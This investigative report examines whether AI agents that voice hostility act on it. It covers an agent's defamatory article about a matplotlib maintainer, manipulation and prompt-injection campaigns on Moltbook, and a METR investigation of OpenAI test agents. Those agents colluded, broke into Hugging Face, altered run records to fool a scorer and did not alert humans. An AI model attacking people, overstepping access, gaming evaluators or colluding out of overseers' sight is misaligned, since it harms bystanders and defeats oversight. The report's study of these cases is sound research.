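The best-documented leak of operators' data came from Moltbook's misconfigured database, which exposed more than 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages as well as the agents' keys, Fortune (2026) reported. This leak is much better established than the identity-release post because the Wiz researchers saw the data themselves. Nagli then contacted Moltbook and helped it fix the flaw. No agent chose to expose the data, and the leak did not depend on what agents posted.

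Press coverage from 2026 and the highest-scoring incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected include no confirmed case of an agent that voiced hostility and then deliberately sabotaged its operator or leaked the operator's data. The databases that catalog AI incidents were not fully searched for this report. In the top-scoring incident, the agent MJ Rathbun attacked a software maintainer, not its operator. Some of the other incidents could involve agents that had also posted something hostile, but checking this would require matching each incident to the agent's earlier posts, and most operators don't publish enough for that.

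Operators do talk to reporters when their agents misbehave, so press coverage is a reasonable place to look for dramatic cases. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, said his agent had sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. Someone whose agent had published their identity out of spite would have a much more newsworthy story, and might also need to warn their bank and employer. Nobody appears to have told such a story, which is modest evidence that it didn't happen, though a victim might also stay quiet to avoid drawing attention to the leaked details.

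The same reasoning doesn't work for quiet sabotage, because an operator whose agent does a job badly will usually blame the software and try again without checking what the agent has been posting.

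## MJ Rathbun: an agent that attacked a software maintainer

The best-documented attack by an agent on a person began in February 2026, when the OpenClaw agent MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a free Python charting library. A volunteer rejected the change, and the agent published an article attacking him by name. No other public case comes closer to an agent acting on hostility it voiced online. How well the case fits that description depends on whether anyone told the agent to attack, and on whether it was hostile to humans in general or only to this volunteer.

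### The rejected code

Volunteers maintain matplotlib, which has about 130 million downloads a month. One of the volunteers, Scott Shambaugh, had found a way to speed up some of its code by replacing one function with an equivalent. He wrote on his blog, The Shamblog, that he had measured the gain and written up the solution but left the change for a beginner to make as a way to learn.

On 10 February the agent used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun to submit the change as a pull request, a proposal that a project's maintainers can accept or close. The account's profile had a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, which Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, took as a sign of OpenClaw. Shambaugh closed the request because the task was for human contributors. Matplotlib also requires a person who understands any new code to vouch for it. The maintainers adopted this rule after coding agents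 sent them a surge of poor contributions.

### The article and the log

The agent responded by publishing an article of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", on its own website. It had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions and found speed improvements like the one it had offered, and it accused him of hypocrisy. It wrote that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom". According to The Shamblog, it also searched the internet for personal information about him and used it to argue that he was "better than this". It then posted a link to the article on the closed pull request.

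A log of the episode, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), followed on the same site, dated 11 February. Under the heading "Counterattack", the agent listed writing a "scathing blog post" and making it "a permanent public record". The log also included the commands the agent had used to look up Shambaugh's work, labeled "Research the target", and lessons such as "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The agent planned to watch whether Shambaugh "doubles down", to consider appealing to the other maintainers, and to document future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

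Outsiders can check much of this log, because the pull request, the comments and the articles were all on public pages. The research commands only read data, so they leave no public trace, though the article's contents show that its author had gone through Shambaugh's record.

### What the agent got wrong

The agent was right that Shambaugh had not rejected the code for its quality. He closed the request because an AI agent had sent it. But the agent had no evidence for its claim that he was insecure, and it ignored the reason for reserving the task for people.

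Its charge of hypocrisy also relied on a misleading comparison. In the log, the agent contrasted "his 25% speedup", which the project had accepted, with "my 36% speedup", which it had not. A copy of the pull request in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132* shows that the agent took the 36% figure from benchmarks in the original write-up of the task, where the new code cut one operation from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh had run those benchmarks himself.

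The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile. Shambaugh wrote that they would not have merged the change no matter who submitted it.

### The apology and the fallout

Within the next two days the agent posted an apology. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* quotes the agent's promise to read project policies and to keep its responses "focused on the work, not the people". The attack article stayed online.

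Shambaugh published his account on 12 February. His impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its article instead of his. This is not a count, but it suggests that the article persuaded some strangers.

The news site Ars Technica then ran a story containing quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. The site admitted that AI had generated the quotations and retracted the story. Shambaugh's blog blocks AI programs, and he guessed that a chatbot had made up the quotations when it could not open the page. Somebody launched a cryptocurrency token called RATHBUN an hour or two after the story took off on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

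Meanwhile, the agent went on submitting code to other projects and writing about that work. A reader commenting on The Shamblog reported that strangers had by then filled the agent's GitHub pages with prompt injections to steer it and with a string of text that makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue. What the agent wrote after it became famous is therefore weak evidence of how it behaved when left alone.

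### The operator's account

Six days after the attack, the agent's operator posted anonymously on its site, calling the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it could not access the operator's personal data.

The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent did. So probably no company has a complete record that could settle the case, and it is not publicly known which model wrote the attack.

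The operator had told the agent to set up its own scheduled jobs to check for mentions on GitHub, find projects, fix bugs and open pull requests. The agent also had to blog often, so that the operator could read the site instead of getting messages. The operator's messages were usually five to ten words long, such as "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me".

According to the operator, nobody ordered the attack or read the article before it appeared. When the agent reported negative feedback, the operator replied, "you should act more professional". The key sentence in the operator's account, as The Shamblog reproduces it, is "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Read literally, this is an admission, but the statements on either side are denials, so the operator probably left out a "not".

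The operator apologized conditionally, writing, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize" (quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*). The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. In a GitHub comment, the agent had argued that an operator can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt, but this operator could have switched the agent off at any time. The account became inactive around the time the operator came forward, and Shambaugh asked for a permanent shutdown.

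### The persona file and Moltbook

The operator published the agent's persona file too. It opens by calling the agent a "scientific programming God" and includes the line "Don't stand down. If you're right, you're right!" Other lines encourage the agent to have strong opinions, call things out and push back when necessary. But the file also recommends "charm over cruelty". Its "only real rule" is not to be an asshole or leak private information, and "everything else is fair game".

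Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It has none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. A blogger he quoted, Theahura, called it "a very tame configuration" and pointed out that the agent "was not told to be malicious".

The operator could not say when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added to the file or changed. The agent had connected to Moltbook early on, and the operator assumed that its files had gradually changed there. This is possible, because OpenClaw's default persona file includes text that encourages the agent to edit it.

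However, a person probably typed at least part of both lines, judging by their spelling and apostrophes. The free-speech line misspells "amendment" in "USA 1st ammendment", and language models seldom misspell common words. Shambaugh counted that line among those that sound human. He also noticed that the operator's statement uses curly apostrophes while the agent's posts use straight ones. In the copy of the persona file on his blog, "Don't stand down" is the only line with curly apostrophes. Neither clue is conclusive, since the agent could have copied text from elsewhere.

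Dated copies of the file and the agent's transcripts would test the operator's guess. If the two lines were missing before the agent joined Moltbook, and a later transcript showed the agent adding them, the guess would be right. That transcript would also show what the agent had read just before. If the lines were already in the earliest copy, they did not come from Moltbook. The file also contains an instruction for the agent to tell its user about any change, so the operator's messages might include a notice. Shambaugh asked for the file's history, but nobody appears to have published it.

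An agent does not always rewrite its persona file extensively. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, one operator found that the agent had left most of the default file unchanged and added only a short section on what it had learned. One case is not enough to show how often such files change substantially.

Even proof of drift would not show that the two lines caused the attack. To show that, someone would have to repeat the same rejection many times, with and without the lines, on each model the operator had in rotation.

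### Whether anyone ordered the attack

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without an order, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

His main evidence is the record of the account's activity on GitHub. The account was active for 59 hours without a long break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, at regular intervals day and night. The attack article appeared eight hours in. The clues differ in which of the other two explanations they count against:

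| Clue | Against a person posing as an agent | Against an order from the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 59 hours of steady activity | Strong: nobody works like this by hand | None: one short message could have started the attack |
| Long, researched posts in quick succession | Strong: too fast for a person working by hand | None: an agent works just as fast on request |
| Prose typical of AI, unlike the operator's | Strong | None: the agent would write the same way to order |
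| An apology and no other attacks | Weak | Moderate: someone trying to cause trouble would probably have continued |
| The operator's denial | Weak | Depends on the operator's honesty |
| A persona file that could explain the attack | Weak | Weak: it makes an order unnecessary but does not rule one out |

Most of the evidence therefore shows that an agent was running and wrote the text. Much less of it indicates whether the operator gave an order, so the 75% and 20% estimates are less reliable than the 5% estimate.

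According to Metodo Viral's *Autonomous agents and online harassment in the AI era*, the operator's statement is probably genuine, because whoever published it had access to the agent's GitHub account. The operator could still have lied in it, and is anonymous and did not reply to MIT Technology Review. Shambaugh acknowledged that the statement and the persona file might be invented. He also considered whether the operator had staged the attack to profit from the RATHBUN token, but thought it more likely that opportunists had launched the token.

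Gizmodo made the best sceptical case before the operator's account was known. It found an earlier post on the agent's site, "Today's Topic", that looked like a template for blog entries, with blanks such as "[interesting finding]". It concluded that a careless person had directed the agent to produce hyperbolic posts. The operator later confirmed part of this, admitting they had told the agent to blog frequently. However, the template is about lessons learned and doesn't mention attacking anyone.

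Shambaugh argued that the agent's willingness to write the article was alarming either way, because ChatGPT or Claude would refuse if asked to do so on their websites. A reader of The Shamblog replied that an operator would only have needed to ask for an emotional response to discrimination, not for a hit piece. That is plausible, so we can't tell from the article alone which instruction, if any, came before it.

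No outsider has seen the agent's prompts, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* uses the word "allegedly". Four of the six reports it lists are Shambaugh's posts. He has been unusually careful for a victim, publishing the activity data and listing the evidence against his own view, but the public record still depends heavily on him.

Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people suppose whether the agent acted on its own. If a person ordered the attack, the case shows that harassment has become easy and hard to trace. If no one did, software attacked someone who stood in its way. The answer makes no difference to his reputation, but it does matter for deciding whether an agent acted on an attitude of its own.

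### How the case measures against the five conditions

A model almost certainly wrote the article. The same agent probably submitted the code, published the article and posted the link, since all three came from one account. The operator rotated between models, but this complicates the picture only slightly, since every model would have worked from the same files.

Besides expressing contempt, the article made false and damaging claims about Shambaugh by name, and strangers read and believed them. He described it as the agent's attempt to bully its way into the software by attacking his reputation. He coped well because he already understood OpenClaw agents and had removed much of his personal information from the internet, but someone less prepared could have suffered more.

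The case does not show an agent acting on an anti-human post, because the article did not express contempt for people as a group. The agent attacked one reviewer and "gatekeepers like" him, and it asked projects to welcome contributions from "anyone — human or AI". It came closest to taking sides between humans and machines in the log's phrase "AI contributor rights", but it was demanding to be allowed to contribute, not calling for people's defeat or replacement. Nobody appears to have found earlier anti-human posts by this agent, though the case would need another look if any turned up on Moltbook.

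The article was itself the attack, and no known threat came before it. Only the log announced anything the agent could later have carried out. The agent did keep submitting code, as it had said it would, but it apologized instead of continuing the fight, and Shambaugh found no other attacks. The operator's remark about acting more professionally may have prompted the apology, but this can't be confirmed because the exact time of that message isn't public.

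It is harder to decide whether the persona file means the operator directed the attack. The operator told the agent not to let humans "bully or intimidate" it, to call things out, to blog often and to answer critics without asking first, which made a public quarrel likely. On this reading, the agent was following its instructions, and the operator could have foreseen trouble without intending it.

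The other reading gives more weight to the agent's assigned job, which was to fix bugs. The operator told it not to be an asshole and never mentioned researching critics or guessing at their psychology. A programmer with the same instructions might have written an annoyed reply and moved on. The agent instead searched a volunteer's history, invented motives for him and published the result with his full name.

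The second reading fits the details better. Someone who read the instructions beforehand would expect an argumentative agent, but probably not a personal smear. The attack therefore seems to have gone beyond what the operator asked for, though the operator was still responsible for it, having left the agent almost unsupervised. Even if Shambaugh is right that nobody ordered the attack, it would not count as an agent acting on anti-human posts, because the agent's hostility was a grievance about one rejection and can be explained without any hatred of humanity.

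### The agent that Wikipedia blocked

A similar case followed a month later on Wikipedia. Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial modeling company Covexent, ran an agent called Tom and told it to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). The agent used the account TomWikiAssist and wrote about subjects such as Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with written principles.

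Volunteer editors identified the account as an AI agent in early March and blocked it indefinitely for running bot scripts without approval. In a blog post on 12 March, the agent called the block "Fair" but complained that its edits had been accurate and that nothing had provoked the decision, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned*. It also objected to the editors' questions, writing that they had "interrogated" it about "whether I was real enough to have made those choices", according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*.

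The agent went beyond blogging and filed a conduct complaint against human editors, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. The complaint could have had consequences for the people it named, but it went through Wikipedia's own procedures, which leave the decision to other people. In the passages that reporters quoted, the agent complained about its treatment but, unlike MJ Rathbun, did not invent bad motives for anyone.

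This case also has a named operator. Jacobs confirmed that he ran the agent and said he might have suggested that it write about the episode, according to Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text*. If he did, the agent wrote the blog posts at his direction. It may still have made the complaint without direction, because his reported remark concerned only the writing.

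In both cases, an operator had let the agent choose its own work, the agent had a blog where it could complain, and volunteers turned it away. Neither agent is known to have expressed contempt for people in general. The two cases cannot show how often agents retaliate, because reporters hear about agents that publicly attack the people who refused their work, but not about agents that move on to the next task.

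## Calls to other agents and what came of them

MJ Rathbun and Tom each worked alone. A hostile agent could do far more harm if it persuaded others to join it, and on Moltbook every agent had an audience of thousands. Many posts there called on other agents to rise up, go on strike, talk in private or join a church. A call counts as recruitment only if at least one other agent acts on it, and a reply promising support isn't enough.

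### Manifestos and a strike

"THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE" drew thousands of comments, but there is little sign that it won followers. Riegler and Gautam (2026) recorded 65,306 upvotes for it in the site's first days in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*. Its score is 190 in the data that Zhang and colleagues used, which run to 5 February. Moltbook may have removed fake votes in between, since its voting system had a known flaw.

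Zhang and colleagues also sorted the replies to attack posts, a category that covers anti-human rhetoric as well as scams and injected commands. About 17% of the replies discussed the post as philosophy, 7.5% warned against it or reported it, and 4.9% went along with it. The researchers could see only what agents wrote on Moltbook, so the agents that went along may have done nothing more than agree.

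Some of the highest-scoring calls probably came from one person. Three of the top four posts in the same data, all urging agents toward autonomy, came from the accounts EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan. Li concluded that a single controller ran these three accounts and a fourth, WinWard. The four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of all comments on the site, almost all on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart.

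Li also found 118 identical posts titled "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans". They offered to trade upvotes, and all came from accounts that posted at highly irregular intervals. Anti-human content overall fell from 0.43% of posts before the February shutdown to 0.14% afterward. Almost all of it (96.6%) was in top-level posts, so agents were not passing it along in conversation.

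A group called the Coalition looked more organized. Riegler and Gautam counted 110 posts from 84 agents in its community over three days. Its most prominent member, Senator_Tommy, wrote about a "purge" of inefficient agents, not people. Senator_Tommy also announced a shared "resource pool" and later reported it half complete, though nothing beyond these posts shows that it existed. Zhang and colleagues found 141 accounts with numbered names beginning "coalition_node_". If these accounts belonged to the Coalition, as their names suggest, one operator may have created many of its members.

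The clearest test of whether agents would answer a call to action was a proposed strike. According to Alexander, an agent named ClaudeAlliance proposed that agents switch to open-source models for 24 hours on 1 March, which would cost the companies that sell access to models some income. Two other agents, DialecticalBot and DialecticClawd, offered to join. Alexander wrote that even a small strike would make him take Moltbook more seriously, but nobody appears to have reported one.

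He had doubted that the agents could carry out the strike, which was a month away. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models at the time, succeeded about half the time on programming tasks that take a person four hours. He expected this limit to be temporary, because the length of the tasks that models could complete was doubling about every five months.

### A private language and a messaging app

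Platformer reported that one agent complained on Moltbook that "the humans are screenshotting us", and that other agents then proposed an "agent-only language for private communication". Nobody appears to have shown that agents created and used such a language.

Agents could easily have picked up the idea of a secret language from their training data. In 2017, Facebook researchers found that chatbots they had trained to negotiate had drifted into their own shorthand, and the press covered it as a secret language. Dhruv Batra, who worked on that experiment, told Fortune (2026) that today's models were probably trained on the coverage, so "we're hearing an echo of an echo of an echo".

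Stewart linked two viral screenshots about private communication to marketers who were promoting AI messaging apps. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Moltbook's Episode Turns Out To Be Theatrics*, a person wrote one of the fakes that Karpathy quoted, which suggested that bots wanted spaces away from human observers.

Eudaemon_0, one of the best-known agents on the site, campaigned for encrypted messaging that "humans watching the feed" could not read, while insisting that it did not want secrecy. Alexander discovered that Eudaemon_0's own operator had built the app it recommended, Claude Connect. He considered this a case of "excessive AI loyalty" rather than rebellion, perhaps with some direct steering by the operator. The operator would want the agent to promote the app, whether or not they asked for each post.

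The number of agents that used the app isn't publicly known. Alexander inferred that at least one did, because Eudaemon_0 had begun to write constantly about *ikhlas*, an Islamic term for sincerity. The agent said it had learned more about the idea in a "private conversation" with Al-Noon, an agent that reminds its operator of prayer times. Alexander guessed that the app keeps messages from other agents permanently in the receiving agent's prompt. If he is right, one agent changed another's behavior for days through a private channel. This exchange was harmless, but a hostile recruiter would need the same ability.

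Agents could already talk privately through Moltbook's direct messages, without a new app. Moltbook's standard instructions told agents to check these messages at every heartbeat, according to *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, a report by security researchers at Zenity Labs. The site's staff could presumably read the messages, and outsiders could too until Moltbook fixed its database.

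### The church

The most successful call on Moltbook was religious. On 30 January an operator known as rk tweeted that his agent had designed a faith called Crustafarianism overnight, written its theology and built a website for it. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes the tweet: "i woke up to 43 prophets".

A human may have prompted the agent to do this. Li traced the founding post, which announced that 63 prophet seats remained, to an account that posted at very irregular intervals. Alexander also suspected human guidance, although rk insisted that the project was independent. Michael Riegler, who co-wrote the risk report, pointed out in Science News Explores' *Bots have their own social network, and it's worrying experts* that a person can tell a bot to start a church, and outsiders will think it was the AI's idea.

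Zhang and colleagues found 153 posts and 51 subscribers in the church's Moltbook community during the first nine days. On its ClawHub page, the church claims that after 34 days it had more than 850 members and 1,200 verses of scripture, and had filled all 64 prophet seats.

ClawHub's *Church of Molt*, the directory's review of the software agents use to join the church, found that the software registers the agent with the church's server, stores a key on the operator's computer, and adds text to SOUL.md and a memory file. The agent therefore carries the church's words into every later session, which is a much stronger effect than a reply or an upvote.

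Crustafarianism was not hostile. Riegler and Gautam ranked its community among the most positive on the site. But a hostile group could use the same method, and its recruits would keep the hostile lines long after the original post had dropped out of the feed. The church's page has a warning that agents should join only if their operators have explicitly asked, so agents that followed it joined at their operators' request. But an agent could ignore the warning, and it's unclear whether it was there when the first prophets signed up.

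Other movements did less well. A rival faith, Emergence, relied on spam, and 52 of the 62 comments that Riegler and Gautam collected from its promoter, TokhyAgent, were identical. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes a "Claw Republic", which an agent founded as the "first government & society of molts". An agent could found something with one post, and 47.3% of the communities that Zhang and colleagues studied died within an hour of creation. Alexander found that most projects won no support beyond the agent that started them, and a few attracted one or two others who promised to help but had no lasting effect.

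He did find one offer that seems to have worked. An agent promised a dollar in cryptocurrency to any agent that would review its operator's product and post about it, and at least one agent appears to have done so and collected the money. The task was short, the reward was clear, and the agents didn't have to remember a plan for a month.

### How often agents answered each other

To organize in public, agents would have to answer each other, and they seldom did. Zhang and colleagues found that 88.8% of comments responded to a post rather than to another comment, and no thread went more than four replies deep. They also found that when one agent had responded to another, the second had responded to the first only 4.1% of the time.

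*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) put reciprocity at 19.7%. Li found only 1.09%, but counted comments on posts and left out replies to comments. The four flooding accounts may also explain part of the gap, since they commented on huge numbers of posts and few agents would have answered them. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), whose data end on 4 February, the day before the flood, found 12.9%.

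All of these figures are below the 30% to 70% that *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* cites for some human networks. In the same data, only 6.5% of comments received a reply.

Many of the comments had little to do with the posts above them. *Form Without Function* (2026) found no argumentative connection between comment and post in 64.6% of cases. Zhang and colleagues found that 51.2% of comments were exact duplicates of other comments, and that one text appeared 10,637 times.

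These numbers make it unlikely that agents planned anything complicated in public threads. They are much weaker evidence on whether a single post can prompt its readers to act, because an agent can act on a post without replying to it.

### How ordinary posts moved agents to act

Two Zenity Labs researchers, whom The Decoder names as Stav Cohen and Joao Donato, tested this by publishing Moltbook posts with a link to their own server, which recorded the network address of every visitor.

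New posts disappeared from the feed within minutes, so the researchers first tested drafts in a private copy of it, using agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. The agents mostly ignored posts that looked like crude injected commands, and they skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam. They responded much better to posts that told a story or discussed how agents work.

The researchers then ran the campaign from several accounts, using software to vary the wording, and upvoted their own posts. One post received 19 comments from other agents and 35 upvotes, 14 of them from the researchers' accounts.

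In less than a week, more than 1,000 addresses in over 70 countries contacted the server, making more than 1,600 visits in total. The United States accounted for 468 of the addresses. Zenity Labs counts each address as one agent, but this is approximate because an agent's address can change and several agents can share one. Some agents also published their own versions of the posts, so the message spread beyond the accounts the researchers controlled.

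The researchers only asked agents to open a harmless web page, which limits what the experiment proves. Agents that browse the web follow links all the time, and one that opens a page might still refuse to send money or delete files. But getting an agent to open a page is a useful first step for an attacker, who can put any text there for the agent to read. Zenity Labs argued that a malicious actor could have used the same route to give agents far more harmful instructions.

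People designed this campaign, chose its message and ran its accounts. The researchers looked for agents collaborating on a large scale by themselves and found no evidence of it.

### Who was already using the channel

Many posts on Moltbook tried to get agents to do things for someone else's benefit. Three studies counted these posts, but their totals can't be added together because the studies used different definitions and covered overlapping periods.

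| Study | What it counted | What the posts sought |
|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam, 28–31 January | 506 posts with injected instructions (2.6% of 19,802) | Upvotes and followers, in the case of the most prolific account |
| Zhang and colleagues, 28 January–5 February | 15,915 attacks in posts and comments: 61.5% ready-made requests to a website's programming interface, 31.9% social engineering (manipulation by persuasion), 3.7% prompt injection | Various; the best-known social engineering posts urged agents to drop their safety guidelines |
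| *When Agents Talk*, 28 January–13 February | 3,378 malicious posts (1.48% of 228,684) | Passwords and keys, control of the operator's computer, installation of untrusted skills, internet traffic sent through strangers' servers |

A few accounts posted a large share of this material. The most prolific account in Riegler and Gautam's data, thehackerman, published 60 posts, 59 of them duplicates. An account named after Adolf Hitler wrote 17 of the 28 comments that contained ready-made commands. It sought followers and told agents that any hesitation they felt was "trained compliance".

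Tran (2026) wrote in *Lessons from Moltbook* that researchers had found a single actor behind most of the injection activity. That claim fits the 28 comments but not the 506 posts, of which thehackerman wrote at most about 12%.

It is hard to tell whether an agent ever began such a campaign by itself. One account, samaltman, filled hundreds of threads with text meant to trick other agents into shutting themselves down. Its operator said the agent had gone rogue after he told it to save the environment. Alexander didn't believe him, because the plan was far more sophisticated than anything else he had seen an OpenClaw agent do. *When Agents Talk* attributes the danger to malicious people, who can exploit agents because they are "designed to be trusting".

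Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an agent that complained of abuse by its operator and claimed to be sharing the operator's cryptocurrency key in revenge. Other posts from the same account contained hidden instructions meant to make agents that read them transfer funds. Some agents recognized the trap and warned others in the comments.

The researchers did not establish who wrote the posts or whether any agent lost money. The complaint was probably bait, since it attracted readers to an account that was trying to rob them, and resentment would not explain the rest of the scheme after the first post.

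To document a successful call, someone would have to find a hostile post written by a model, a second agent that read it, and an act that the second agent would not otherwise have carried out. The Zenity Labs experiment showed that posts on Moltbook can produce such acts, at least when the request is harmless and people write the campaign. Agents have also recruited each other elsewhere, as on the message board that OpenAI's agents shared in July 2026, but without voicing hostility to people. Nobody appears to have documented a hostile agent recruiting another. The best evidence would be in the second agent's transcript, which its operator would have little reason to read unless something had visibly gone wrong.

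## Serious harm by agents that voiced no hostility

OpenAI's agents used their message board in July 2026 to organize an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No agent on Moltbook is known to have done harm on that scale. Yet the main independent investigation of the attack describes no manifesto or threat against people. Operators have also lost email, files and databases to agents that aren't known to have expressed any ill will. These cases help show how well the presence or absence of hostile posts predicts harm.

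### How the attack on Hugging Face began

The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages.

From 7 July, OpenAI researchers launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified security flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. The test's developers intended every target to be breakable this way, but they estimate that 30% to 40% are not. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a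 public model, with its usual filters against hacking switched off for the test.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. But agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave each other messages through a shared service. On 8 July one agent used it to ask for help, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

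The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the targets. They held off submitting them because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer, the software that grades each attempt, would check their transcripts for cheating. They spent days trying to get around this check, but OpenAI had not set it up, so the flags alone would have earned a pass.

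On 11 July, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face's servers to try to learn how the scorer worked, and they gained access to private databases and code. About 700 agents took part in the attack overall. Many agents also tried to alter the records of their own runs to fool the scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small alterations. The attack faded on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

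### Why the agents joined

METR had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the reasons that appeared in them. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
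| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The researchers did not have time to check the labels carefully, so the exact numbers may be off, but the overall picture fits the reasoning they quote. The same model classified the main motive as learning about the scorer for around 60 of the agents and as finding solutions or records for about 30, although the two were often hard to separate.

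Every reason in the table concerns the test or the other agents. The agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold useful information, though some had only a vague idea of what that might be. One of the attack's main coordinators reasoned that it had plenty left of its budget (the amount of work OpenAI allowed for each run) and could "help broader ecosystem" by looking.

METR found strong evidence in a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts that agents often recognized they were doing something unintended, and it found no case of an agent concluding that the attack was allowed. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

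OpenAI had asked for hacking, but only of the assigned programs. The attack on another company was not a directed act, because a reader of the instructions would not have expected it. It was also not follow-through, because there is no known hostile post for it to match.

### Recruitment and the "collective"

Calls for solidarity on Moltbook mostly produced comments. The agents on OpenAI's board wrote fewer slogans but helped one another much more, probably because they had similar tasks and nearly all ran on the same model.

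The agents' most active organizer before the attack was one that METR calls PHASEONE[big], with part of its name removed at OpenAI's request. It had the same task as the agent that started the board, and a much larger budget. The older agent handed over its notes, and PHASEONE[big] went on to send hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it.

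PHASEONE[big] also appointed recruiters to find agents that were running out of budget and persuade them to try experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing but might teach the others something. One agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told the agent that it had nothing left to lose and that the result "saves hundreds", and asked it to "please honor commit". The agent's reasoning ended, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice... We'll honor." METR believes the agent went ahead but did not confirm this.

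During the attack, other agents took over as coordinators and divided the work into "lanes". Only 25 of the 100 sampled agents showed signs of having been given an assignment. Most seem to have joined without being recruited, after reading what others had posted. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

Agents often called the group a "collective" and other agents "peers". One wrote, "We should obey collective," when it agreed to risk its own run. Agents usually shared what they found even when it did not help with their own task, and METR did not notice any that left the work to others while pursuing only their own goals. An OpenAI researcher suggested that this may be because OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate with other agents in certain situations. The investigators did not look into this explanation.

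In the passages that METR quotes, the obstacle is the scorer, and the sacrifices are for other agents trying to get past it, though talk of obeying a collective could sound, out of context, like machines uniting against people. The tone on the board was often friendly. Agents congratulated and thanked each other, and several apologized after setting off false alarms.

### The agents that held back

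METR describes one agent that saw that another had probably uploaded harmful files to Hugging Face, judged this malicious, and declined to join the attack. The investigators do not say how many others refused, but they found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did.

Sometimes an agent's doubts limited the harm it did without ending it. One agent realized that a key it had obtained could restart or delete machines that Hugging Face was using. Because of the ethical risk, it decided not to do either, and as far as the investigators know, it never did. But it continued to use its other stolen access.

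In the clearest case of restraint, an agent that had gained access to an email account considered emailing the owner of a private dataset for permission to use it. It worried that this would be social engineering and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the message as unwanted contact with a person outside the test, and the first agent obeyed.

The agent that cast the veto is named 38148C on the board. An agent with the same name had found the Hugging Face logins that the others used, and it later discovered the first way into the company's servers. METR found that names on the board usually referred to one consistent agent, so the agent that refused to let another send a polite email was probably also central to the break-in. Neither concern for people nor contempt for them easily explains this. The model may have had a firmer rule against deceiving a person than against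 breaking into a computer.

A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person to the hacking or cheating, and none of them did. According to the AI model that summarized these cases, some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." Some reported the problem to the board instead. One of these called for urgent containment after it saw a private key in a log, but its warning went to the agents causing the problem.

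### Whether anyone looked for contempt

METR does not report any contempt for people, but it did not search for hostility. Its researchers had a model search every transcript for twelve kinds of behavior, including attacks on Hugging Face, help for other agents, deception of people, evasion of security checks and attempts to alert someone. They say they no longer recall some earlier searches they ran on a smaller sample.

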